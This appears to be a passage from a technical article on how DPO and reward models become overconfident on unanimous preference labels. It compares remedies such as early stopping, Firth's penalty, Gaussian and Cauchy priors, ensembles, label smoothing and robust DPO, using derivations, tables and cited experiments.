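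### When language models get worse

Experiments with language models support stopping early, though unanimous labels may not be the reason. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss), with seven values of β. When β was small, most runs of the largest model produced their best summaries, as judged by GPT-4, within the first quarter of an epoch. After that, quality fell while the KL divergence from the reference model kept rising.

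After a quarter of an epoch, no pair has appeared twice, so the decline can't come from repeated training on the same labels. SLiC also performed much like DPO, although its loss is zero for every margin above 1. *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (Bao, Sakaue and Takezawa, 2025) shows that, for linear models, such a loss prevents the endless growth that the logistic loss produces. Runaway margins therefore can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is that all three losses leave the probabilities of responses outside the data undetermined. IPO, which gives each gap a finite target, seemed less prone to the decline, though.

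### Signs to watch during a run

The most useful warning of overconfidence is a loss that rises on held-out pairs while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and every margin has the same size. The held-out loss starts at 0.69 and is lowest, at 0.61, when the margin is 0.85 and the model's confidence is exactly 70%. The loss returns to 0.69 at a margin of 1.8 and reaches 1.5 at a margin of 5, although the model still ranks the same pairs correctly.

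Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in an image classifier. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise using the error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop. That is sensible for a classifier, whose decisions stay the same if all its scores double, but it is bad advice for DPO, where larger margins move the policy further from the reference.

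Held-out loss has limits too. It is an average, so it can hide too much confidence on disputed pairs and too little on clear ones. If a filter removed disagreements from the whole dataset, they are missing from the held-out pairs as well, and the loss may keep falling while the model becomes far too certain about what people in general prefer. The loss also covers only responses in the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, consider it unreliable for early stopping because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of what the model generates. Collecting several votes per held-out pair would capture the missing disagreement, but the loss would still not cover responses outside the data.

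Training margins show runaway confidence most directly, especially if they keep growing after the model ranks every training pair correctly. Recording their spread as well as their average helps, since a few pairs may have much smaller margins than the rest. The margins alone can't show whether the confidence is justified. They can also stay small when β is small, even if the policy has moved far, so the log-ratio gap is a better measure of that movement.

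Recording the log probabilities of winners and losers separately shows whether the margin is growing because winners are becoming more likely or because losers are losing probability faster than winners. A drop in the winners' probability is not by itself a reason to stop. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in their experiments that summaries at first improved as winners became less likely, and got worse only after the winners' probability had fallen past a certain point. They explain that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the winners beforehand, so almost any movement away from it makes those responses less likely. The log probabilities of winners and losers don't show which responses gained the probability that the winners lost.

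Averaging $-\log\pi(y|x)$ over responses sampled from the current policy estimates its entropy, which falls as the policy concentrates on fewer responses. The same samples can be used to estimate the KL divergence from the reference. Both estimates cover responses that appear nowhere in the preference data, which the other signs miss. But entropy also rises with length, so longer answers can hide a loss of variety. Entropy can also stay high when the model gives the same answer in many wordings, or when probability has moved to a wide range of bad responses. An average over prompts can hide a complete collapse on a few of them, so it helps to check the lowest per-prompt values and read some of the samples.

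## Penalized likelihood and priors

Unlike early stopping, penalized likelihood makes the best fit finite, by adding a term that penalizes extreme parameter values. In Bayesian statistics, this term is the logarithm of a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone sees the labels. Statisticians have long used such penalties on separated data. The penalties work well in models with few parameters but don't transfer easily to language models.

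### Firth's method on a single pair

David Firth proposed his penalty in 1993 to correct a bias: in small samples, maximum likelihood estimates are too extreme on average. In simulations for *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, this bias persisted even with 150 events per variable, while Firth's estimates stayed close to unbiased throughout. His method adds half the log determinant of the Fisher information $I(b)$ to the log-likelihood:

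$$\ell(b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big|I(b)\big|.$$

The Fisher information measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at $b$, and so how precisely the data can determine the parameters. The added term is the logarithm of Jeffreys' prior, which describes the same prior beliefs under any parameterization.

For one pair, the only parameter is the margin $m$. Each vote contributes $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$ to the information, so $n$ votes contribute $n$ times that. If $k$ of the $n$ votes favor A, the objective is

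$$k\log\sigma(m) + (n-k)\log\sigma(-m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big[n\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

Splitting the last logarithm and collecting terms gives

$$\big(k+\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\log\sigma(m) + \big(n-k+\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\log\sigma(-m) + \text{constant}.$$

This is an ordinary log-likelihood with half a vote added to each side. It peaks where $\sigma(m) = (k+\frac{1}{2})/(n+1)$. A single vote for A therefore gives a probability of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and a margin of log 3, or 1.10. Ten unanimous votes give 10.5/11 = 0.955 and a margin of log 21, or 3.04. The margin still grows with the number of unanimous votes, but it no longer grows without limit as training continues. Firth's method gives the same probability, 0.75, for a four-to-one vote as for a single vote.

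With a finite margin, β again controls the policy. The log-ratio gap is $1.10/\beta$, so one vote multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.25 at β = 5, by 3 at β = 1, and by about 59,000 at β = 0.1.

### Finite estimates in larger models

When comparisons share parameters, Firth's method adds different amounts to each. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021) explain in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* that each observation receives half its leverage as an extra vote for each of the two outcomes. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly an observation determines its own fitted value. The leverages add up to the number of free parameters, so the extra votes do too.

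The three consistent labels in the earlier example were a over b, b over c, and a over c. Only score differences matter, so there are two free parameters and two extra votes to distribute. The scores were infinitely far apart under maximum likelihood, but with the extra votes they become 1.03 for a, 0 for b and −1.03 for c. The model now predicts that a has a 74% chance of beating b and an 89% chance of beating c.

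Kosmidis and Firth (2020), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, prove that the penalized estimates are finite for every possible set of labels, as long as no feature is redundant. When any coefficient goes to infinity, the determinant of the Fisher information matrix goes to zero, so its logarithm goes to minus infinity. The log-likelihood never exceeds zero, so the penalized log-likelihood also goes to minus infinity.

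They illustrate this with the first 262 games of the 2014–15 NBA season, in which the Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of their games. Standard software gave the 76ers a score of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, and no warning. Both values are actually infinite. Taken at face value, they would imply no significant difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games. Firth's method gave every team a finite score and a finite standard error.

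A finite standard error can also be misleading. With a fixed schedule of games, only finitely many results are possible, so the estimates have a maximum. If the true difference is far above that maximum, the usual confidence interval will never contain it.

Kosmidis and Firth also prove that the penalty pulls the fitted probabilities as a group toward 50%, where the determinant is largest. Replacing the factor ½ with another positive number $a$ changes the strength of the pull. For a single pair, this adds $a$ votes to each side. At $a = 0.1$, a value others have proposed for predicting rare events, one vote gives a fitted probability of 92% instead of 75%. Kosmidis and Firth call the choice of $a$ an open research question.

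### The pull toward 50%

In medicine, this pull is a known drawback. Puhr and colleagues give an example in which 5 of 100 patients without a risk factor and 1 of 5 patients with the risk factor have a complication. Maximum likelihood reproduces these rates of 5% and 20%, while Firth's method predicts 5.4% and 25%, which raises the average prediction from the observed 5.7% to 6.4%. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model-Based Regression Standardization* (Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki, 2026) reports the same effect in 2,717 joint operations, where the estimated infection risk for smokers rises from 1.7% to 2.2%.

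Puhr and colleagues propose an intercept correction that keeps the other coefficients from Firth's method and uses maximum likelihood to refit only the intercept, the constant term that sets the overall rate. The average prediction then equals the observed rate again.

This correction has no useful counterpart in a pairwise model. Swapping the two responses must reverse the sign of the margin, which rules out a constant term unless the order of presentation affects the judges. If we added an intercept, it would represent an advantage for the response listed first. DPO lists the winner first in every pair, so the first response wins 100% of the time, and matching that rate would require an infinite intercept, which is the separation problem again. If we listed the responses in random order, the observed rate and the average prediction would both already be about 50%, so there would be nothing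 to correct.

Puhr and colleagues' other correction adds a variable that marks the extra votes as artificial. In a single pair, this variable can account for the extra votes by itself, so the real vote can still drive the margin to infinity. A closer counterpart to this correction would be to multiply all margins by one factor, chosen so that the average probability given to winners matches how often new judges agree with the label.

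The pull toward 50% is also less harmful here than the medical examples suggest. If 80% of judges prefer A and only one judge votes, maximum likelihood gives A 100% four times in five and 0% otherwise. These predictions average 80%, but each is wrong. Firth's method gives A 75% or 25%. Its average is too low, at 65%, but the typical (root mean square) error falls from 40 to 25 percentage points.

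### Other priors on the same pair

The table compares four penalties on a pair whose votes all favor A. Each cell shows the margin and the probability the model gives A.

| Penalty | 1 vote | 10 votes | 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite (100%) | infinite (100%) | infinite (100%) |
| Firth's method | 1.10 (75%) | 3.04 (95%) | 5.3 (99.5%) |
| Gaussian prior, strength 0.1 | 1.63 (84%) | 3.36 (97%) | 5.2 (99.5%) |
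| Cauchy prior, scale 2.5 | 0.98 (73%) | 3.21 (96%) | 5.8 (99.7%) |
| Phantom item, ¼ win and ¼ loss each | 2.02 (88%) | 3.95 (98%) | 6.1 (99.8%) |

A Gaussian prior is equivalent to a ridge penalty, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}m^2$ to the loss. The margin that minimizes the penalized loss satisfies $n\,\sigma(-m) = \lambda m$. The left side is the upward push from the votes, and the right side is the prior's pull toward zero. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and one vote, both sides equal 0.163 at a margin of 1.63. The pull grows in proportion to the margin, so very large margins incur a large penalty however strong the evidence.

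A Cauchy prior has much heavier tails, so its pull weakens at large margins. In the table, it shrinks the estimate more than the Gaussian prior does after one vote, but less after 100. In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) recommend a default scale of 2.5, reasoning that a typical change in an input rarely shifts the log odds by more than 5, enough to take a probability from 1% to 50%. They chose the scale so that the prior resembles half a success plus half a failure, which for a single pair is exactly Firth's penalty. In their tests on a collection of datasets, models with Cauchy priors predicted better than those with Gaussian priors.

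The default prior assumes that the user has put all inputs on a common scale, because a prior that suits age in years is wrong for age in months. Whether it is weak also depends on the amount of data. In a study of 55 lupus patients, *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (2014) estimates that this prior carries as much information as two to six patients. A prior with that much information would outweigh a single preference label.

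Other penalties add invented comparisons to the data. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) describes adding fractional wins and losses to each pair, or having every item win and lose a fraction of a game against a phantom item with a score of zero. Both behave like ridge penalties when scores are small. For example, half a win each way adds about $m^2/8$ to the loss when the margin $m$ is near zero, but the penalty grows only linearly at large margins. The phantom item also fixes the overall level of the scores, which pairwise fractions leave undetermined.

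The ranking can depend on which pairs receive the invented results. In Yan's four-item example, adding 0.1 wins each way to every pair ranks item 2 above item 4, but adding 0.5 reverses them. These two items were never compared, so their order depends on invented results. Yan therefore adds fractional wins only to pairs that were compared, and proves that a unique finite fit then exists exactly when the comparisons connect all the items. With this method, the ranking in the example stays the same for fractions from 0.001 to 2.

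None of these default strengths comes from preference data, but we can estimate one by collecting a second vote on a sample of pairs. If two judges disagree on a share $d$ of pairs and we have no other information, the winner of a single vote should get a probability of $1-d$, the chance that another judge agrees. Adding $a$ votes to each side gives the winner a probability of $(1+a)/(1+2a)$, which equals $1-d$ when $a = d/(1-2d)$. Firth's half vote is correct if judges disagree on 25% of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues' judges disagreed on 35% of close comparisons and 13% of easy ones. The formula gives 1.17 votes per side and a margin of 0.62 for the close comparisons, and 0.18 votes per side and a margin of 1.90 for the easy ones. A single constant between these values would make the margins too large for close comparisons and too small for easy ones.

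### A test on school essays

Comparative judgement is a way of grading in which judges repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, compared four penalties for it:

- Firth's method.
- The phantom item from the table.
- The ε-adjustment, which moves each item's number of wins toward half its comparisons, by at most 0.3.
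- The α-adjustment, which adds the same small fraction of a win each way between every two items, including those that never met.

Each simulated assessment had 100 items and 20 rounds, with each item in one comparison per round. The true scores had a standard deviation of 2 and followed one of three distributions. Pairings were either random or adaptive, with adaptive pairing matching items that had similar records so far. Each of the six combinations of distribution and pairing method had 1,000 simulated assessments. With random pairings, all four penalties kept errors small. With adaptive pairings, all four exaggerated the differences between items, though the α-adjustment did so much less than the others.

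Adaptive pairing exaggerates the winner's estimated strength because it matches items of nearly equal quality. When two strong items are compared, one has to win, and a win over a strong item raises the winner's estimate a lot. With few comparisons, nothing corrects the exaggeration.

Hamilton and Tawn then reanalyzed judgements of 150 English exam essays. One group of judges had compared them under an adaptive schedule and another under a random one, with 13 or 14 judgements per essay in each case. If a penalty works, the spread of its estimates should be similar under both schedules and close to the spread from all the data combined.

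| Penalty | Spread, adaptive | Spread, random | Spread, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | no finite fit | 1.52 |
| Firth's method | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment (0.3) | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Phantom item (0.25) | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment (0.3) | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment (0.5) | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Firth's method is accurate on the random schedule, where eight essays had won or lost every comparison. On the adaptive schedule, its estimates have almost three times the spread of those from the combined data. The α-adjustment does best there, even though it adds made-up results for pairs of essays that were never compared, which Yan's method does not do. Hamilton and Tawn recommend Firth's method for random pairings because it requires no arbitrary constant. For adaptive pairings, they recommend the α-adjustment followed by a bootstrap correction, which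 simulates new assessments from the estimates, measures the average error and subtracts it. In their simulations, this removed nearly all the bias.

The result is a warning for projects that collect votes mainly on pairs with a small predicted margin, since that is also adaptive pairing. It is less relevant to typical preference data. An essay with 13 judgements usually has both wins and losses, so the penalty only refines an estimate, but when a response has one comparison, the penalty alone determines how large the margin becomes.

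### More parameters than pairs

Firth's term is undefined for a model with more parameters than pairs. Each pair contributes information about only one direction in parameter space, that of its difference vector $d_i$. With fewer pairs than parameters, some directions receive no information, so the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity for every setting of the parameters. Even with enough pairs, the matrix for a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store.

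*On the Importance of Firth Bias Reduction in Few-Shot Classification* (Ghaffari, Saleh and colleagues, 2021) deals with the same problem in image classifiers trained on a few examples per class. It replaces the determinant with the product of the nonzero eigenvalues and simplifies the result to a penalty that pulls each prediction toward equal probabilities for all classes. In the paper's experiments, this penalty raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, while a ridge penalty mostly made no significant difference.

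If the difference vectors of the preference pairs are linearly independent, the product of the non-zero eigenvalues equals $\prod_i \sigma(m_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)$ times a constant. The repaired penalty uses half the logarithm of this product, which is equivalent to adding half a vote to each side of every pair. The model has enough parameters to set each margin separately, so every pair with one label ends at a margin of 1.10 and a probability of 75%, whether the loser is a decent answer or a string of random characters. (Label smoothing with ε = 0.25 has the same optimum.) This prevents runaway confidence, but the repaired penalty no longer uses anything the pairs have in common. Ghaffari and colleagues note that the equivalence generally fails for deep networks, whose features change during training.

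The original method does apply to a reward model that trains only a linear last layer. With 4,096 non-redundant features and 170,000 pairs, the information matrix is invertible and small enough to compute. Recent work extends the theory to models with many parameters, as long as they have fewer parameters than observations. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023) find in large simulations that a simple rescaling makes Firth's estimates accurate in this setting, even where maximum likelihood has no finite estimate. In *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood for p/n → κ ∈ (0,1) logistic regression*, Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2023) analyze a different prior, under which the estimate always exists and ordinary maximum likelihood software can compute it.

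But a finite margin can still be very large. The extra votes from Firth's penalty add up to the number of parameters, so with 4,096 parameters and 170,000 pairs, each pair gets about 0.012 extra votes per side. If the features could separate the data and give every pair the same margin, that margin would be about 4.4, or 99% confidence from one label per pair. In such a model, conflicting labels on similar pairs probably limit confidence far more than Firth's penalty does.

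A tuned ridge penalty may be the better choice for a last layer. In Puhr and colleagues' simulations, ridge regression predicted probabilities more accurately than Firth's method and its corrected versions in all but one scenario, though it overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. Those results are weak evidence about separation, because it occurred in at most 4 of every 1,000 simulated datasets and the researchers excluded them.

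### Priors on parameters and priors on behavior

In a large network, a ridge penalty on the weights is easy to add and in principle enough to make the optimum finite, because the loss can't fall below zero and the penalty grows without limit as the weights grow. But the size of the weights is a poor guide to the size of the margins.

Let $g$ be the length of the gradient of a pair's margin with respect to the weights. Near the starting point, reaching a margin $m$ requires moving the weights by at least $m/g$. A penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared movement therefore acts on the margin like a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda/g^2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a pair with $g = 1$ ends at a margin of 1.63, which is a predicted preference probability of 84%. A pair with $g = 100$ ends at 9.3, or 99.99%. Both pairs have the same prior on the weights and the same evidence of one label.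 The confidence differs because the second pair's margin is more sensitive to the weights, which is unrelated to how many judges would agree.

Even for a single pair, the result depends on which quantity the prior describes. With β = 0.1, a Gaussian prior of strength 0.1 on the margin gives a log-ratio gap of 16.3, which multiplies the odds of A over B by about 12 million. The same prior on the log-ratio gap gives a gap of 0.49, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. Firth's method gives a fitted probability of 75% that A is preferred in both cases, because Jeffreys' prior doesn't depend on the choice of parameter.

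Weight decay, the most common penalty in neural network training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Another problem is that it pulls weights toward zero, and a language model whose weights are all zero is useless rather than cautious. The pull makes more sense for adapters, small sets of added weights that developers train while leaving the original model fixed, because an adapter with weights of zero leaves the reference model unchanged.

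At the low learning rates common in preference training, weight decay also has very little effect. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, each step shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of one millionth and a coefficient of 0.01, a thousand steps shrink them by 0.001% in total. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) sets the coefficient to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples to regularize more when data are scarce, which gives 0.01 for 10,000 examples. This coefficient depends on the number of labels but not on the number of votes per pair.

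A prior on behavior would instead describe the quantities that matter, such as the share of judges who are likely to agree, or how far the policy may plausibly move from the reference. Penalties on rewards or margins come closer to this. For example, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains a language model on a tournament among its own completions, and estimates each completion's strength with a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. A symmetric prior pulls the strengths toward a neutral baseline, so even undefeated and winless completions get finite scores, which then serve as rewards. The prior acts directly on the scores, so the number of weights in the network doesn't affect it.

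A penalty on the margins of observed pairs doesn't determine how much probability the policy gives to other responses. Limiting that probability requires a penalty on the whole policy, such as a KL term computed on sampled responses.

### Bayesian and ensemble reward models

The methods so far use a prior to find one best set of parameters. A Bayesian model instead averages its predictions over the whole posterior, which is the distribution over parameters given the prior and the labels. With the Gaussian prior from the table, the best single margin after one vote for A gives an 84% probability that A is preferred. Averaging over the posterior lowers this to 78%, because it includes margins near and below zero that remain plausible after one vote. With Jeffreys' prior, the average is 75%, the same as Firth's estimate.

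The posterior mean of the margin may not exist. Under a Cauchy prior with one vote for A, the most probable margin is 0.98, but the posterior density falls only as $1/m^2$ for large margins, too slowly for a finite mean. The posterior mean of the preference probability always exists, because no probability exceeds 1. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* gives the exact conditions under which posterior means exist under separation. It also finds that a standard sampling algorithm explores the posterior more slowly with Cauchy priors than with lighter-tailed ones.

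For large networks, developers have to approximate the posterior. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that improved calibration by approximating it only for the adapter weights. It also describes work that used the resulting uncertainty to reduce over-optimization when picking the best of several responses. The paper's own model treats the reward as a random variable and updates its distribution from a few demonstrations. These methods still start from a prior on weights or on a latent reward, so their confidence about a pair with one label depends heavily on assumptions that can't be tested with that label.

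*Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses a Bayesian posterior to find which training pairs led a reward model to reward superficial features, rather than to limit confidence. It samples the posterior around the trained model, then retrains with new weights on the pairs. It assumes that the parameters lie in a bounded region, which guarantees a finite best fit. But when the data are separable and the last layer is linear, the boundary of that region determines the confidence, much as the clipping range does for Wills and colleagues.

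The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) explains that Bayesian reward models capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and shrinks with more data. Disagreement among judges remains however much data one collects. If 80% of judges prefer A, a perfect model would estimate that share as 80% with no epistemic uncertainty. With one vote per pair, a model can estimate the share only from patterns across many similar pairs.

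Ensembles are an approximation that needs less computation. Developers train several reward models, average their scores, and treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty. *Pessimism's Paradox* trains each member on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the original pairs with repetition. But resampling can't create a conflicting label. If the full dataset is separable, so is every sample, and all members can become equally overconfident about the pairs they share. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the pairs, however, and the predictions of members not trained on a pair are a fairer test of how well the other data support its label.

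*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that good ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model, but that the problem persists when the members share errors. Members trained on the same data, with one vote per comparison, all learn from the same votes for less popular responses. *PIRA* (2025) also describes the protection from ensembles as partial, and many uncertainty-based methods as too complex to apply easily.

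Uncertainty estimates can still be useful after training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each response's reward before choosing the best of several responses. This can prevent the selection of responses unlike those in the training data, whose rewards are least reliable. The penalty doesn't change the reward model's margins, so it doesn't protect a DPO policy, which has no separate selection step.

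## Label smoothing and corrections for label noise

Label smoothing also makes the best fit finite, but by changing the labels instead of adding a prior. Each label counts as 1−ε of a vote for the recorded winner and ε of a vote for the loser, so no pair stays unanimous. Many other methods also try to account for wrong labels, but few of them limit confidence. Robust DPO, one of the best known, increases it.

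### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell applied label smoothing to DPO in a 2023 note and called the result conservative DPO, as Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan recount in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). For one pair with margin $m$, the loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m) - (1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero at

$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

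With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the margin m stops growing at log 9, or about 2.20, where the winner's preference probability is 90%. Smoothing changes the pair's weight in a gradient step from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$. This weight is negative when the margin is above 2.20, so further training reduces the margin.

The limit also holds when pairs share parameters. Smoothing includes both results of each comparison in the loss, so no choice of parameters can rank everything correctly, and the data always overlap. A linear reward model therefore has a finite best fit for every dataset. However, smoothing limits only the margin, and at β = 0.1 a margin of 2.20 still multiplies the policy's odds by 3.5 billion.

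### Smoothing as extra votes

If $k$ of $n$ labels favor A, label smoothing gives A a probability of $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)k/n$. Adding $a$ votes to each side gives $(k+a)/(n+2a)$. The two are equal when

$$a = \frac{\varepsilon n}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With one vote and ε = 0.25, $a$ is one half, which matches Firth's penalty. But $a$ grows with the number of real votes, whereas Firth's penalty on a single pair always adds half a vote per side.

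| Votes, all for A | Extra votes per side, ε = 0.25 | Margin, ε = 0.25 | Margin with half a vote per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.10 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.10 | 5.3 |

Under label smoothing, a hundred judges who agree produce no more confidence than one. Collecting more votes also doesn't remove the bias that smoothing introduces. If 99% of judges prefer A, the correct margin is 4.60, but with ε = 0.1 the fitted margin approaches 2.11 as votes accumulate.

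This makes no difference to a pair that has one vote and its own parameters. It matters for general preferences that a model learns from thousands of pairs, because smoothing weakens those as well. If clearer explanations win 80% of the time across a dataset, a model with a clarity feature would learn a margin of 1.39 without smoothing and 1.05 with ε = 0.1.

### Why a model of wrong labels doesn't limit confidence

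Conservative DPO looks like the natural loss for data in which a share ε of the labels is reversed, but the exact likelihood for such data is different. The probability of recording a label for A is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m).$$

Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the observed label when labels are flipped with probability ε. For a pair with unanimous labels, that probability keeps rising toward 1−ε as the margin grows, so the exact likelihood has no finite optimum. The optimal margin in conservative DPO is finite because the method minimizes the upper bound, not because of the assumption that some labels are wrong.

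If we learn that 10% of labels are clerical errors, we should trust each label a little less, but we still don't know whether judges disagree when nobody makes an error. They could be unanimous on the other 90%. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy, counting both incorrect and ambiguous preferences. A model of flipped labels treats both as errors, although a fifth of readers may sincerely prefer the shorter answer about the blue sky.

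### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues object to conservative DPO because it biases the fit. Averaged over random flips, the smoothed loss doesn't equal the DPO loss on the correct labels. Their own method, robust DPO, subtracts the expected effect of the flips. With $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$, its loss for one pair is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

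Suppose the correct label favors A, and $m$ is A's margin. With probability 1−ε the recorded label is correct and contributes this loss. With probability ε it is reversed and contributes the same expression with the sign of $m$ changed. When these are averaged, the $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel and the coefficient of $\ell(m)$ is $\big((1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big)/(1-2\varepsilon) = 1$, so the average is exactly the DPO loss on the correct label.

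The trouble comes from the minus sign in front of the second term. Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the loss simplifies to

$$\ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

This loss is the ordinary DPO loss minus a multiple of the margin, so it has no lower bound. For ε = 0.1 the multiple is 0.125, and the loss is −12.5 at a margin of 100 and −125 at a margin of 1,000. The pair's weight in a gradient step is $\sigma(-m) + 0.125$, which approaches 0.125 instead of zero as the margin $m$ grows.

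Conflicting labels can restore a finite optimum if there are enough of them. When a share $p$ of a pair's labels favors A, the slope of the average loss is $\sigma(m) - (p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. A finite optimum requires the fraction to be below 1, which happens only if $p$ is below $1-\varepsilon$. At $p = 1-\varepsilon$, the loss behaves like DPO's on unanimous labels, and above that it has no lower bound. The table shows the probability that each method assigns to A when the pair has its own parameters.

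| Share of labels for A | DPO | Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 100%, infinite margin |
| 100% | 100%, infinite margin | 90% | 100%, loss has no lower bound |

If 80% of judges prefer A and the developer counts the other 20% as errors, ε is 0.2 and robust DPO pushes the model's predicted preference for A toward 100%, even though the labels conflict.

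The constant push also removes the protection that a large β gives under gradient descent. In the two-response example with β = 3, DPO took 182,000 units of time to reach a log-ratio gap of 5, while robust DPO with ε = 0.1 takes about 6.

Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by assuming that parameters and policy scores are bounded, which limits every margin. Under these assumptions, they prove that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO with correct labels, or 25 times as much when ε is 0.4. But their bound on the error grows exponentially with the range of scores allowed, so it guarantees little if margins can become large.

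The lack of bias also helps less in training, because it holds for any fixed policy, averaged over the labels that might have been recorded, whereas training fits the policy to the labels that were recorded. When each pair has only one label and the model has enough parameters to fit each pair separately, there is no reversed copy of the label to cancel the extra push toward the recorded one.

### How robust DPO could still win

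In experiments, robust DPO did better than these results suggest. Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of IMDb movie reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to pick the winner of each pair and kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed. They then reversed 40% of the labels and trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, about 1.6 passes through 10,000 pairs.

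| Method | Mean sentiment score |
|---|---|
| DPO, correct labels | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

The classifier would label a given pair the same way every time, so the true preference probability in this task is 1 for every pair. Any label that differs from the classifier's is therefore an error, as robust DPO assumes. The test also doesn't penalize overconfidence, since a policy that always wrote the same glowing review would score close to 1.

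If we treat the preference for positive reviews as one shared feature that wins 60% of the recorded labels, DPO settles at a margin of 0.41. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.4 settles at 0.08, which hardly changes the policy. Robust DPO has no finite optimum, which is correct here.

The gradient weights lead to the same conclusion for a short run. When a DPO model has reached a margin of 3 in the right direction, a reversed label has 20 times the weight of a correct one (0.95 against 0.05). Robust DPO with ε = 0.4 adds 2 to both weights, so the reversed label has only 1.4 times the weight. Correct labels are 1.5 times as common, so training still moves in the right direction. The errors cancel across thousands of pairs before the model has time to memorize individual labels.

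The second experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, where nobody knows how many labels are wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε and found 0.1 best for robust DPO. They then measured how much each method improved the starting model's win rate against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
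| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The comparison favors robust DPO somewhat, because the researchers tuned ε for that method and then gave conservative DPO the same value.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) later found the same order in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of about 20,000 labels, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for two epochs, and gave robust and conservative DPO the true flip rate. Averaged over the three rates, the win rate against a model trained with DPO on the unreversed labels was 45.3% for robust DPO, 40.7% for DPO and 36.8% for conservative DPO.

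These results probably reflect how quickly each loss moves the policy more than how good its optimum is. In the same experiment, DPO trained on unreversed labels for one epoch won only 37.8% of comparisons against the version trained for two epochs, so these policies still gained from moving further from the reference. A loss with larger gradients has an advantage at that stage. Conservative DPO had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs (66.2%, against 65.2% for DPO and 64.6% for robust DPO), despite its low win rate.

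### Iterative data smoothing

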